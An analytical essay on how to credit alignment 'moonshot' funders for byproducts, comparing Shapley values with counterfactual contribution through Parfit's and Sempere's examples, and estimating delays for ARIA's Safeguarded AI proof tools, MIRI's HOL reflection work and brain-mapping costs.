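Joey (2018), in *Triple counting impact in EA*, describes how people count overlapping contributions more than once in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and time. Someone might hear of the movement from one group, sign giving pledges run by two others, and donate $1,000 on the advice of a fourth. If each group spent $500 on this donor, each can report that it raised $2 for every dollar it spent, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

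Joey's other example is Fortify Health, a new charity. Its founders could claim all the credit for it, because it would not have existed without them. So could Charity Science, which helped them start it, and the early donors.

The same three claims can arise over a moonshot's tool. Suppose again that the tool is worth 100 and the mainstream alone would have produced one worth 60. The moonshot now consists of its staff, the incubator that set it up and a funder, and it would have produced nothing if any of them had been missing.

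| What each party reports | Staff | Incubator | Funder | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole tool | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Its counterfactual contribution | 40 | 40 | 40 | 120 |
| Its Shapley value, with the mainstream as a fourth contributor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

If all three are removed at once, the world loses 40. If each party claims the whole tool, the claims add up to 300, which ignores the mainstream baseline and counts the same gain three times. Each party could honestly report 40, as long as nobody added the reports together.

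The moonshot's side gets 30 in the last row but only 20 when it counts as a single contributor, although the tool is the same. Sempere found the same problem in an invented case where an Indian state vaccinates 3 million people and a small charity's reminders bring in another 500,000. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but about 45,000 if the government consists of ten agencies that are all necessary. Because the choice of who counts as a contributor can change everyone's share, an assessor should settle the list before calculating the shares.

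In practice, the parties are rarely all indispensable. A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, said on Joey's post that it rarely claims more than 30% of the impact when someone changes career. It usually assumes that the person would have made the same change half a year to four years later without its help. Another commenter had asked organizations how much credit they deserved for a policy change, but couldn't interpret answers like "40%". Asking when the change would have happened without them worked better.

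E11 Bio, its incubator Convergent Research and its four supporters could all truthfully mention E11 Bio's brain-mapping technology in their annual reports. A reader who added up the six reports could count the technology six times.

Joey compares the problem with one at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from separate diseases. An employee added up the figures for malaria, diarrhoea, tuberculosis and measles in one poorer country and got more deaths than the country had from all causes. Joey suggests that organizations publish their methods, agree on a common one and let outsiders check the results. The employee could spot the error because they had a total to compare with. For a byproduct, an assessor has to estimate the total value before checking whether the claims exceed it.

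### Should a funder try to maximize its share?

Sempere argues that people should use Shapley values to choose what to do as well as to divide credit. If Newton and Leibniz would each have invented calculus without the other, their counterfactual contributions are both zero, which seems a poor account of who invented it. In another of Sempere's examples, ten people each release a copy of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and the first release causes all 10 million units of damage. Each person can say that the damage would have happened anyway, but each one's Shapley value is 1 million units of damage.

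The main argument concerns two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that costs $2,000 and is worth 15, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. The joint project is worth nothing if it is only half funded.

| | Bob pays towards the joint project | Bob funds a separate project |
|---|---|---|
| Alice pays towards the joint project | 15 | 10 |
| Alice funds a separate project | 10 | 20 |

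If Alice expects Bob to pay towards the joint project, she should join him, because 15 is better than 10. Bob reasons the same way about her, so they produce 15 when they could have produced 20. If they compared Shapley values, each would get 7.5 from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so both would choose separate projects.

But counterfactual reasoning supports the better outcome just as well, depending on what Alice expects of Bob. If she expects him to fund a separate project, she should do the same, because 20 is better than 10. *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft by the philosopher Derek Parfit, analyses this pattern of payoffs, in which neither person can improve on the worse outcome alone but both could do so together. Parfit thinks the problem is mostly theoretical, because both people can see which outcome is best and predict that the other will aim for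 it. They might still go wrong if a joker had convinced each that the other would choose the worse option. Two foundations can usually sort that out with a phone call, without changing how they measure their impact.

Choosing by one's share of the credit can also do harm. Parfit (1984) criticizes this reasoning in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people are ready to stand on a platform that will raise the lift and save them. A fifth person who joined them would get an equal share of the credit, twenty lives, but could instead save ten other people alone. If the fifth person joins the four, those ten die, and the miners would have been saved anyway. A moonshot would make this mistake if it joined four teams that could build a proof library without it, because a fifth of the library was worth more than the small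 tool that only the moonshot would build.

In another version, only four people can reach the platform and all four of us are needed, but I could save fifty people elsewhere. My equal share of the hundred is twenty-five. If I leave because fifty is more than twenty-five, fifty more people die than if I had stayed.

Someone who prefers Shapley values can reply that the calculation should include what I could do alone. I then add 50 if I arrive first, second or third, and 100 if I arrive last. The average is 62.5, which is more than 50, so I should stay. But this calculation requires knowing the most that each group could achieve, and anyone who knows that can see, without working out anybody's share, that the four of us should save the hundred miners.

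Sempere also offers an informal proof that donors who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. The proof can't cover donors who, like Alice and Bob, compare an equal share of a joint project with what they could achieve alone, because the miners are a counterexample. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls the Shapley value "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate. But people who are cooperating can choose the plan that does the most good in total, and use Shapley values afterwards if they need to divide a reward.

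### When nobody was necessary

The calculus example is a case of overdetermination, and Christiano claimed that RLHF was too. In Parfit's example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person did wrong.

In 1984 Parfit answered that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, and that the same goes for benefits. To keep the set from including everybody, he limited it to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the effect if they had all acted differently. The two killers form such a group. Adding the dancer Fred Astaire would make a larger group that could also have prevented the death, but Astaire had nothing to do with it.

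This test helps trim a list of acknowledgements. If a moonshot and a company finish equivalent tools in the same month, they share the credit. A workshop that both teams attended gets no credit if they would have built the tools anyway. But the test doesn't always pick out a single group. Suppose five people stand on the platform when four are enough. Any two of them could have prevented the rescue by staying away, so ten pairs tie as the smallest group, with no reason to prefer one.

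Parfit also says that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that is already too large to need them. That gives a funder a reason not to pay for a third team if the first two are certain to succeed. But real teams often fail, so a third may still be worth something as insurance.

By 1988 Parfit had decided that he never needed to appeal to what groups do together, and that the effects of single acts were enough. He treated blame separately and distinguished two views. On one, blame depends partly on the harm a person causes. On the other, which he found more convincing, it depends only on what the person intended and tried to do, because the rest is luck. Parfit was writing about killers, but a prize committee has a similar choice. If two teams independently prove a theorem and one publishes a week earlier, a committee that rewards results might pay only the earlier team, while one that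 rewards good judgment and effort would pay both.

A committee also has to decide whether to count people who would have done the work but didn't. Sempere supposes that if the Iodine Global Network, a charity that promotes iodized salt, had never existed, another organization would have taken its place. The network's counterfactual contribution is then zero, but Sempere gives it a Shapley value of half the benefit. The other half must go to an organization that did nothing. Similarly, if a job is worth 100 and three equally good people apply, the employer's share is 75 and each applicant's is 8.3, including the two who weren't hired. Potential rivals matter when estimating what would have happened anyway, but it would be strange to give them part of a prize.

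### Next grants and past work

The two proofs of Parisi's conjecture suggested using marginal (counterfactual) contribution to decide the next grant and shared credit to judge past work. A commenter on Joey's post gives an example that supports the first half of this rule. One group would do research for $6, another would publicise it for $6, and together they would raise $10. Neither would raise anything without the other. If the research is certain to happen, paying $6 for the publicity raises $10 and is worthwhile. If neither group has begun, a funder would have to pay $12 to raise $10. Each group's Shapley value is $5, less than its cost, so a funder relying on Shapley values would rightly fund neither group before work starts, but would wrongly reject the publicity once the research is done.

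The commenter adds a harder case, in which the research group will go ahead only if it expects publicity. Paying for the publicity then also causes the other $6 of spending, so the funder should count both costs. Sempere makes a related point about repeating a success. If saving a life takes $5,000 from each of four parties, each can say it saved a life for $5,000, but saving another will cost $20,000. A foundation that helped pay for one proof tool and wants ten more should therefore budget for every stage.

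The marginal figure must also account for other funders' responses. Suppose a charity's decision to spend $1 million on bednets persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000, which would otherwise have gone to something half as good. The charity's counterfactual contribution is $1.2 million, its own $1 million plus the $200,000 improvement in the use of the foundation's money. If the charity would have spent its million anyway, the foundation's contribution is $400,000, so the two figures add up to more than the $1.4 million spent on nets. The Shapley values, $1.1 million and $300,000, add up to exactly that amount. The same calculation applies to a moonshot that attracts company money. It should be credited with the company's whole payment only if the company would otherwise have wasted the money.

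The rule fails when funders predict one another's choices. Suppose three funders can each back a different team at a cost of 1. Each team has an independent 50% chance of building a tool worth 3, and a second working tool adds nothing. The first team adds 1.5 in expected value, the second 0.75 and the third 0.375, so the best plan is to fund one team. If each funder expects the other two to pay, each expects to add only 0.375, and nobody pays. If each expects the others to stay out, each expects to add 1.5, so all three pay, spending 3 for an expected value of 2.6. Shapley values don't help, since with all three teams funded each team's share is 0.875, which is still less than its cost. Parfit's advice to aim for the obvious best outcome doesn't help either, because three equally good plans differ only in who pays. The funders have to talk to each other, take turns or draw lots.

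Funders who know that others use the marginal figure can also exploit it. In one of Sempere's examples, Alice waits until Bob has paid for half of the joint project, so that she can claim all 15 units for her own half. If Bob waits too, nobody funds it. Bob could also commit his $1,000 publicly and early. Alice would then complete the joint project, because her money adds 15 units there and only 10 in a separate project, and the total would be 15 units instead of a possible 20. Completing it is the right choice for Alice if she will never deal with Bob again. If they meet every year, she might do better to announce that she won't complete projects she had no say in.

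Rewarding past work by shared credit can attract redundant work once people expect the reward. Suppose a prize of 90 is divided among all the teams that build a tool, in proportion to their Shapley values, and three teams are certain to succeed. A fourth team that is also certain to succeed would add nothing but would win 22.5, so it will enter if the work costs less than that. Paying each team only for its counterfactual contribution would avoid this waste, but the three teams would then get nothing, and if they all foresaw that, none would start. The sponsor could instead limit the number of entrants before work begins, or pay one team in advance.

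## Proof assistants and AI-assisted verification

Safeguarded AI is a useful first case because its funder, ARIA, has already acknowledged that much of one part would probably happen anyway. ARIA's rule is to fund only work that would be unlikely to happen otherwise. In November 2025 it cancelled the largest award it had advertised for the program, £18 million for machine learning, because it had come to expect many of the same capabilities from mainstream AI. The rest of the £59 million program is still running, and the same doubt applies to each of its other outputs.

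The baseline here excludes all of Safeguarded AI but keeps the researchers, the AI companies and every other funder. Only open tools count as substitutes, because ARIA wants rival companies and governments to be able to check each other's proofs, except that a closed AI model also counts if outsiders can pay to use it, since anybody can check a proof it finds. The time limit is five years for software to matter, because AI is changing the field quickly, and ten years for mathematics.

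### What ARIA planned and what it cancelled

In the 2024 thesis, David Dalrymple, Ammann's predecessor as director, planned a workflow based on Guaranteed Safe AI in which AI would do three jobs. Some models would help experts write the world model and the safety specification for, say, a power grid. Others would train a controller for the grid. A third group would search for a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour stays below a limit, and write it as a certificate that a small, simple program could check. People would have to trust that program, the world model and the specification, but not the AI that searched for the proof.

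Dalrymple argued that ARIA was needed because "very little R&D effort" was going into quantitative safety guarantees. He wrote that this was because most people thought them impossible, or too slow to be worth having. In April 2024 the program that Ammann now directs offered up to £3.5 million for a first year of theory. Later Ammann's colleagues offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interfaces. Finally ARIA offered a single £18 million grant for one organization to do all the machine learning. Up to five teams had already received money to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and applications closed on 1 October 2025.

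Eight weeks later ARIA announced that it had stopped the competition. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought it "more likely than not we'd select zero successful teams", because he now expected many of the capabilities to arrive soon "by default". He mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, who asked why they didn't stop at once.

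This is unusually good evidence about a baseline, because Dalrymple had designed the plan and a director has every reason to believe that his own teams are needed. It is still a forecast, and he said "many" of the capabilities, not all. The capabilities that arrived by default also came in a different form from the one ARIA had planned. ARIA had wanted an organization with strong security and a board that would release models only if the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. Ammann's program later conceded that fast progress had falsified its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA may not have been needed to produce the capabilities, but it was perhaps needed to give them a cautious owner, which the cancellation left untested.

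ARIA moved the £18 million into tools, about the same as the £17.7 million it had offered in its first calls for theory and software. It also dropped the planned second phase of applications in areas such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. In May 2026 Ammann's program opened a £20 million call for teams that would use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. It expected to fund three to six teams, plus one group of attackers to test their work. By autumn it had backed eight projects with £22 million, on targets ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The program ends in late 2027.

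The cancellations left two natural comparison groups. The first is the teams that wrote machine-learning proposals, which had plans, staff and some preparation but received no grant. Their work in 2026 would help show what ARIA's £18 million would have added. The second is the teams that had begun work on applications outside cybersecurity. One of them, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who manage supply chains for medicines and is now working with industrial partners. If those partners fund HASH's tool, then industry was willing to pay for it all along.

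### Who was already working on it

People were verifying real software long before ARIA existed. In 2009 Xavier Leroy, at the French institute Inria, published CompCert, a compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the C source code says it should. In the same year an Australian team completed a proof for seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart. From 2012 to 2017 the US defence research agency DARPA ran HACMS, a program that used formal proofs to remove exploitable bugs. Its teams put verified software, including seL4, into vehicles such as a helicopter, and expert attackers couldn't break it. Kathleen Fisher, who started HACMS, now runs ARIA, so HACMS is a predecessor of Safeguarded AI and did not depend on it. DARPA kept funding this work, and in 2023 it announced PROVERS, a program to let engineers without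 a background in proofs verify large systems.

Lean has a similar history. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft Research in 2013, largely to verify software. In 2017 volunteers started mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics in Lean that now has well over a million lines. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for help in 2020 checking one of his own proofs because he wasn't entirely sure of it, and the volunteers finished in 2022. In 2021 Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, gave Carnegie Mellon University $20 million for a centre for formal mathematics. In 2023 de Moura moved to Amazon, where engineers use Lean to prove properties of Cedar, the company's language for access permissions. That year he also co-founded the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO) to develop Lean full time. Convergent Research incubated the organization, whose early donors included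 the Simons Foundation International and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation.

All of these efforts were under way before ARIA made its first Safeguarded AI grant in 2024. Lean also passes the check for hidden links to alignment. Its incubator has ties to alignment through other projects, including E11 Bio, but de Moura wrote Lean for unrelated reasons, and its main donors fund mathematics and basic science. Lean would still exist if no one had given money for the sake of AI safety.

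AI systems that write proofs also have their own history. In 2020, OpenAI published a language model that proved theorems. The field then attracted more money than ARIA could have matched.

| Who | When | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's AlphaProof | Announced July 2024 | The company's own | Lean proofs of three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
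| Harmonic, a US start-up | Founded 2023 | $75 million in 2024, $100 million in July 2025 | Lean proofs of five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad |
| AI for Math Fund, backed by the trading firm XTX Markets | Launched December 2024 | $9.2 million at first, $18 million by September 2025 | Grants to 29 projects |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek | April 2025 | The company's own | 89% on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems, with a model anyone can download |
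| Axiom, a US start-up | 2025 | $64 million | Lean proofs of problems from the 2025 Putnam competition |

Before ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant, Harmonic and Axiom had together raised about $239 million, roughly ten times as much. Their investors were betting on mathematics first, with verified software as a later market.

### AI proof search

The program added almost nothing to AI proof search because it spent almost nothing on it. If ARIA had funded the grant, a defender could have argued that the program sped up a narrower byproduct, finding certificates that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. That task differs from proving olympiad problems, and the companies in the table were not working on grids, so a dedicated team might have managed it a year or two before anyone else.

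For mathematics, Dalrymple's forecast has held up well. In October 2026, less than a year after the cancellation, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs (OpenAI describes the manuscripts in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). OpenAI says that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, which illustrates why proof assistants are useful. De Moura and the Lean community developed Lean, and OpenAI developed the model through its own research.

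ARIA could still have a small effect on what the models can do. Dalrymple points out that AI companies are eager for difficult new training tasks, and that a proof checker is hard to cheat because a program must be correct in every case, not just in the tests. If ARIA releases a large set of worked examples, such as a verified firewall, companies may train on them. But they can also make such tasks themselves from mathlib or existing verified programs. Without ARIA, a delay of **zero to six months** seems a fair range for AI proof search in general, with the lower end more likely.

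### Verified software

The eight cybersecurity projects are the program's most concrete outputs, but the call set a start date of 1 September 2026, so nobody can judge their results yet.

Little software has proofs because writing them takes so much labor. Verifying seL4 took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, according to Ammann's program, or nearly three person-years per thousand lines. At that rate, a million lines would need about 2,900 person-years. ARIA expected a typical team to have two to four people for 10 to 15 months. That is 1.7 to 5 person-years, enough to verify roughly 600 to 1,700 lines at seL4's pace. If a team verifies 20,000 lines to a similar standard, nearly all of the improvement will have come from better AI and proof tools, most of which ARIA didn't make.

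People without ARIA funding have access to the same AI. SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, in which Ammann invites teams to apply for that funding, describes what had already been done without it. Ordinary language models, given only a formal description of what a program should do, wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in a proof language called Dafny, 44% in another and 27% in Lean. Those tasks are mostly short programs. But in early 2026, the Lean FRO used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library that runs on almost every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original. zlib is about the kind of target that ARIA's call describes, and the Lean FRO, which didn't need ARIA's money, did this months before the call opened.

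The call requires teams to use AI as a central means of proving things that would otherwise be out of reach. This tests whether a project needs AI, but a project can need AI without needing ARIA, because the more it depends on a commercial model, the easier it is for someone else with the same model to do it.

There is a serious argument that public funding would still be needed. ARIA estimates that the cyberattacks such software might prevent cost a trillion pounds a year or more, yet most companies never adopted formal methods, which have existed for decades. As with IFP's free brain maps, a company that hardened an open-source library would be paying for something its competitors could use. On this view, cheaper proofs will help, but companies will still have little reason to pay for some shared work, and a public funder might be the only one willing to verify a dull component that everybody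 depends on.

Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the component. Google has money, skill and an obvious interest in Android's safety. It also has a substitute for proofs. It has been writing new Android code in languages that rule out common memory errors, and in 2024 it reported that such errors had fallen from 76% to 24% of Android's vulnerabilities in about five years. AI companies have a similar interest in software that confines their agents. A firewall for old water-treatment equipment has no such sponsor. The equipment's maker may have gone out of business, and the utilities that use it are small.

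In an abstract for the seL4 (2026) summit, one speaker argues that reaching a large scale depends much less on stronger proofs than on getting real customers to use what exists, and promises to show what modern AI can do when combined with seL4. The talk is further evidence that the seL4 community is pursuing AI on its own. It also suggests that ARIA might add most by helping to get software adopted. ARIA judges applicants partly on how they plan to get their software into use, and it offers introductions to the operators of critical infrastructure, which neither academics nor AI companies have much reason to do.

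The delay for verified versions of important components in general is probably **six months to three years**. It would be six months if cheap AI proofs spread as fast as AI coding did, and three years if components without a rich sponsor had to wait for a public program like PROVERS to reach them. If ARIA picks targets that Google or Amazon would have verified in 2028, its program will have brought their verification forward by only months.

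Some of the gain is also offset by a loss of other verified software. Eight teams of two to four people total 16 to 32 engineers who understand both proofs and security, and most of them would otherwise have verified something else for a university, a defence contractor or a start-up.

### Proof infrastructure for AI agents

Today's proof assistants are designed for people, who write proofs in text files and wait for a checker to verify them. Ammann wants a system for thousands of AI agents working at once. It would store programs and proofs as structured objects and let each agent work on its own copy before merging the results. It would store a theorem only with a valid proof, so checking a proof and saving it would be one operation. It would also keep failed attempts so other agents could learn from them.

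Parts of this already exist. LeanDojo, released in 2023, lets a machine-learning program work with Lean step by step, and Kimina Lean Server, released in 2025, checks large numbers of Lean proofs in parallel for AI training. Harmonic and DeepSeek must have built something similar, because training their models required checking proofs at enormous scale. Anyone who needs only fast, parallel checking would have had it within about a year and a half at most, and perhaps immediately.

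The integrated system is a better candidate for something that would not have happened anyway. Each AI company needs a checker for its own training, but has no reason to build a shared store where competitors' agents can merge their work. Academics could build one, but it would take years of engineering that earns few publications. The Lean FRO is the most likely rival because it has full-time engineers and makes its work public. But its users have well over a million lines of proofs that it must not break, so it would probably extend Lean gradually instead of starting over.

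ARIA's 2024 thesis required the platform to be open, with permissive licences, so that parties who don't trust each other could verify one another's certificates. An AI company's private system would satisfy only that company's own engineers, so it doesn't count as a substitute.

Without the program, an open, integrated system of this type would probably have arrived two to five years later. This estimate is uncertain because no rival has published a plan for the same thing, and a single decision by the Lean FRO could halve the delay. The byproduct may also never arrive. New proof assistants often fail because users don't want to leave the libraries they have. If the platform has a 40% chance of attracting serious users, and 50% of its value would be additional, the expected additional value is only 20% of what the platform would be worth if it succeeded. AI agents may help, since they can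 translate a library from one system to another much faster than volunteers can, but rivals could use them too.

### Modelling languages from category theory

A safety proof about a power grid needs a model of the grid, and often models of other things that affect it. The 2024 thesis gives the example of an epidemic. A lockdown changes when people use electricity, so a model of the disease has to connect to a model of the grid, but epidemiologists and engineers write their models in different mathematical languages. ARIA is betting that category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine, can provide one foundation for all these languages.

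The program made 22 awards for this theory, more than the 10 to 16 it had expected. If it spent the full first-year budget, the average award was about £160,000, enough to employ a postdoctoral researcher for about a year. Many recipients were already well known for the work ARIA paid them to do. For example, Ammann's program lists an award to David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK, who was publishing on this way of combining dynamical systems in 2020. Topos Research UK is the British sister organization of the Topos Institute in California, whose founders, Brendan Fong and David Spivak, published a textbook on applied category theory in 2019. The institute also makes CatColab, a free program in which people from different fields can build models together. DARPA paid category theorists to work on combining models of complex systems from about 2015.

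So the delay is probably short for any one of the 22 projects. The researchers would have written many of the same papers more slowly with money from the UK research councils, the European Research Council or a university, and some would have worked on less practical questions. It would be useful to ask the people who opened Topos's British branch whether they would have done so without ARIA.

For the common foundation, the program asked the theorists to write one "dissertation-length definition" of the languages together. Academic careers reward a new language more than a merger of other people's languages, and I can find no funder that had asked for a merger on this scale. Without the program, the foundation might have come **four to twelve years** later, and there is a fair chance that nobody would have attempted it. ARIA's *Funded projects* already marks at least seven of the theory awards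 as closed. What their leaders do next will help show whether the foundation would have come later or not at all. If they return to separate languages, ARIA's money was holding the common project together.

The weak point of this byproduct is its usefulness. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of databases, which Edgar Codd published in 1970, and to SQL, the database language that grew out of it. The first commercial database to use SQL went on sale in 1979. If ARIA's theorists finish in 2027 and their definition takes as long to reach users, it will reach them in about 2036. Someone who expects AI to transform research before 2032 should give the definition little value in the meantime, or explain why AI systems would adopt it instead of inventing their own.

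### Certificates for uncertain systems

The clearest technical thread in the program concerns certificates for systems that involve chance. A small example shows how they work. Suppose that each minute the pressure in a pipe either rises by one notch, with probability p, or falls by one notch, and that the pipe bursts at notch 10. Give every notch x the score 3^x. If p is 1/4, the expected score a minute later is

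1/4 × 3^(x+1) + 3/4 × 3^(x−1) = 3^x

so the score doesn't grow on average. The pressure starts at notch 0, where the score is 1, and a burst requires a score of 3^10, which is 59,049. If a positive score never grows on average, the chance that it ever reaches 59,049 times its starting value is at most 1 in 59,049. That bounds the chance of a burst, however long the system runs.

An engineer often knows only a range for p. For any p from 0 to 1/4, the expected score, 3^x × (1/3 + 8p/3), is at most 3^x, so the same certificate covers the whole range. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale. Finding one for a real system is hard, because the system may have hundreds of variables and be controlled by a neural network. Researchers therefore train a second neural network to propose a score and use a checker to confirm that the score doesn't grow on average from any state.

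This area was less neglected than Dalrymple's "very little" suggests. His thesis cites 11 earlier works as examples of the certificates that AI might search for, including a survey of learned certificates in robotics and Fossil 2.0, a tool that Alessandro Abate and his colleagues at Oxford released in November 2023, before ARIA published the thesis. In 2021, Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and two others had published a way to train neural networks as certificates of stability. Abate and Giacobbe later won ARIA awards to continue in the same direction. DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy program in 2017 to find guarantees for physical systems that contain machine learning. Dalrymple's claim is more accurate for frontier AI models than for the small controllers that certificates can handle today.

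Without the program, better certificates for a single controller would have been delayed only briefly, perhaps by **six months to two years**, because the leading groups already existed, had other funding and were publishing regularly. The evidence for a longer delay comes from work that combines the program's two theoretical strands. In April 2026 Myers and Matteo Capucci, who both hold ARIA awards, published a paper on building a certificate for a large system out of certificates for its parts. Combined certificates that also allow for ranges of probability would be valuable for something like a national grid, which is too big to certify in one piece. Control theorists were working on combining certificates well before 2024, and a group that included Djordje Žikelić published one approach for learned controllers in 2023. But fewer people were trying to do it for every type of system at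 once, so a delay of **two to six years** seems reasonable for that work.

The arrival model turns these delays into shares of value, if each delay is the average wait under a constant arrival rate.

| Byproduct | Delay without the program | Period | Additional share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI proof search | 0 to 6 months | 5 years | 0% to 10% |
| Verified versions of important software | 6 months to 3 years | 5 years | 10% to 49% |
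| Open, integrated proof system for AI agents | 2 to 5 years | 5 years | 37% to 63% |
| Certificates for one controller | 6 months to 2 years | 10 years | 5% to 20% |
| Certificates that combine across a large system | 2 to 6 years | 10 years | 20% to 49% |
| Common foundation for modelling languages | 4 to 12 years | 10 years | 37% to 68% |

The shares are highest for the byproducts with the fewest outside users, as expected if demand attracts rivals. They apply only if the program succeeds, and the common foundation is the least likely to be useful by 2030. The upper ends for software are probably too high, because a constant rate doesn't account for the chance that AI will soon let a rival build the same thing in weeks. Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the machine-learning grant also applies to the tools, since agents good enough to need a new proof system might be good enough to write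 one.

### An older case: reflection in HOL

HOL is a family of proof assistants that use higher-order logic, a formal language for making statements about functions and sets as well as individual things. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Ramana Kumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, published *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*. It describes one of the few tools for a mainstream proof assistant that came directly from a question about advanced AI.

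MIRI asked how an AI could trust a more capable successor that reasons in the same logic. Ideally, the AI could prove that any statement its successor can prove is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent logic of this kind can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" about its own proofs only where it can already prove φ. An AI that avoids this by giving its successor a weaker logic will have descendants that can prove less and less.

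Fallenstein and Kumar added a strong assumption to HOL, the existence of a type of very large infinite set, which let them construct, inside HOL, a model that gives HOL's statements a meaning. Kumar and others had already shown, with a machine-checked proof, that whatever HOL proves is true in any such model. The new step was a procedure that takes a statement φ and proves that it means the same thing inside the model as outside. A proof that φ is provable then yields a proof of φ. Using an infinite series of ever larger sets, they extended this to model polymorphism, a technique MIRI had devised to stop successors from growing weaker.

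Most of the ingredients came from people who had no interest in AI safety. John Harrison had proved a version of HOL's soundness inside a HOL system in 2006. Kumar, Rob Arthan, Magnus Myreen and Scott Owens published a stronger proof in 2014, in connection with CakeML, a verified compiler for a programming language used to write proof assistants. Jared Davis had built Milawa, a proof assistant that can verify extensions to itself, by 2009, and in 2014 he and Myreen proved it sound. Without MIRI, these people would certainly have gone on studying proof assistants that verify themselves, including Kumar, who wrote his doctorate on the subject.

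The CakeML community's later work shows that it wanted to assure users that software is correct. In 2022 Myreen, Kumar and others published Candle, a HOL-style proof assistant that runs on CakeML, with a proof that it can print only true theorems. A rule that lets the logic use its own soundness in the middle of a proof serves another purpose, and the community had little need for it. It had the skill to write the 2015 procedure at almost any time after 2014, but no particular reason to do so.

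The general result, a machine-checked proof that HOL is sound, did not depend on MIRI. Without MIRI, the reflection procedure might have arrived 5 to 20 years later, which makes 43% to 79% of its value over ten years additional. The 5-year estimate assumes that someone in the CakeML group would have wanted it as an exercise or for a thesis chapter. Model polymorphism in HOL might never have appeared, because only people worried about AI successors had asked for it. MIRI contributed the question and a little time from someone who could answer it.

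The paper also took little away from other work. Kumar probably spent a few months on it that would otherwise have gone to CakeML, which did not visibly suffer. But the results have had little value too. Neither the reflection procedure nor model polymorphism became a standard part of how people use HOL, and no one has built an AI system that replaces itself by this method. Any case for them has to rest on their value to research on agents that reason about themselves, where they would count as progress towards the main goal and not as a byproduct.

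## Brain-mapping tools

In their 2025 proposal for IFP, Adam Marblestone and Andrew Payne call for a wiring diagram of the circuits that make mammals sociable. They note that animals and current AI systems both learn from reward. In mammals, structures deep in the brain produce several, sometimes competing, reward signals that draw animals towards bonding, parenting and play. Nobody has mapped this circuitry completely in any mammal. Marblestone and Payne argue that RLHF shapes an AI model's outward behaviour but seems to leave its hidden goals untouched, and that a map of the biological circuits would give AI companies a "reference design for robust synthetic motivational systems".

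The proposal covers animals with contrasting social lives: male and female laboratory mice, monogamous prairie voles, territorial tree shrews, and naked mole-rats, which live in unusually cooperative colonies. Its $150 million request to Congress includes $50 million for microscopes, robots and storage, and the rest would run the project for five years.

The byproducts are a cheaper way to map mammal brains, the particular tools that make it cheaper, and the maps themselves. Whether anyone could copy an instinct from a wiring diagram concerns the main goal.

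E11 Bio, which Convergent Research set up in 2021 to make brain-mapping tools, is only loosely an alignment moonshot. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) mentions AI safety in half a sentence, in a list that also includes continual learning, energy efficiency, brain disorders and brain simulation. So E11 Bio's whole contribution and the part due to its AI-safety funding need separate estimates.

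### How the price fell

The standard way to map a brain is to preserve it, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people check and correct the tracing. This last step, called proofreading, is by far the most expensive.

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that the first map of a worm's nervous system, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent maps of zebrafish larvae cost roughly $100 per neuron. Faster electron microscopes and AI tracing account for most of this 165-fold fall, and alignment had nothing to do with it. Biologists made the worm map to understand the worm. The zebrafish figure comes from projects such as one that Harvard, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia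 campus and Google began in 2019, whereas E11 Bio announced its first method only in December 2024.

The much lower figures for mice are forecasts, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain. The largest block anyone has densely reconstructed is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million for imaging and another $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. That is $100 to $300 for each of its roughly 70 million neurons, about the same as for a fish neuron or somewhat more.

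| Map | Cost per neuron | Kind of figure | Alignment motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| First worm, 1986 | $16,500 | Estimate of past spending | None |
| Recent zebrafish larvae | About $100 | Estimate of past spending | None |
| Mouse, Wellcome, 2023 | $100 to $300 | Forecast | None |
| Mouse, Schons, $100 million | $1.40 | Forecast | Partly, through E11 Bio |
| Mouse, Marblestone and Payne, "nearer to $30 million" | $0.40 | Forecast | Yes |

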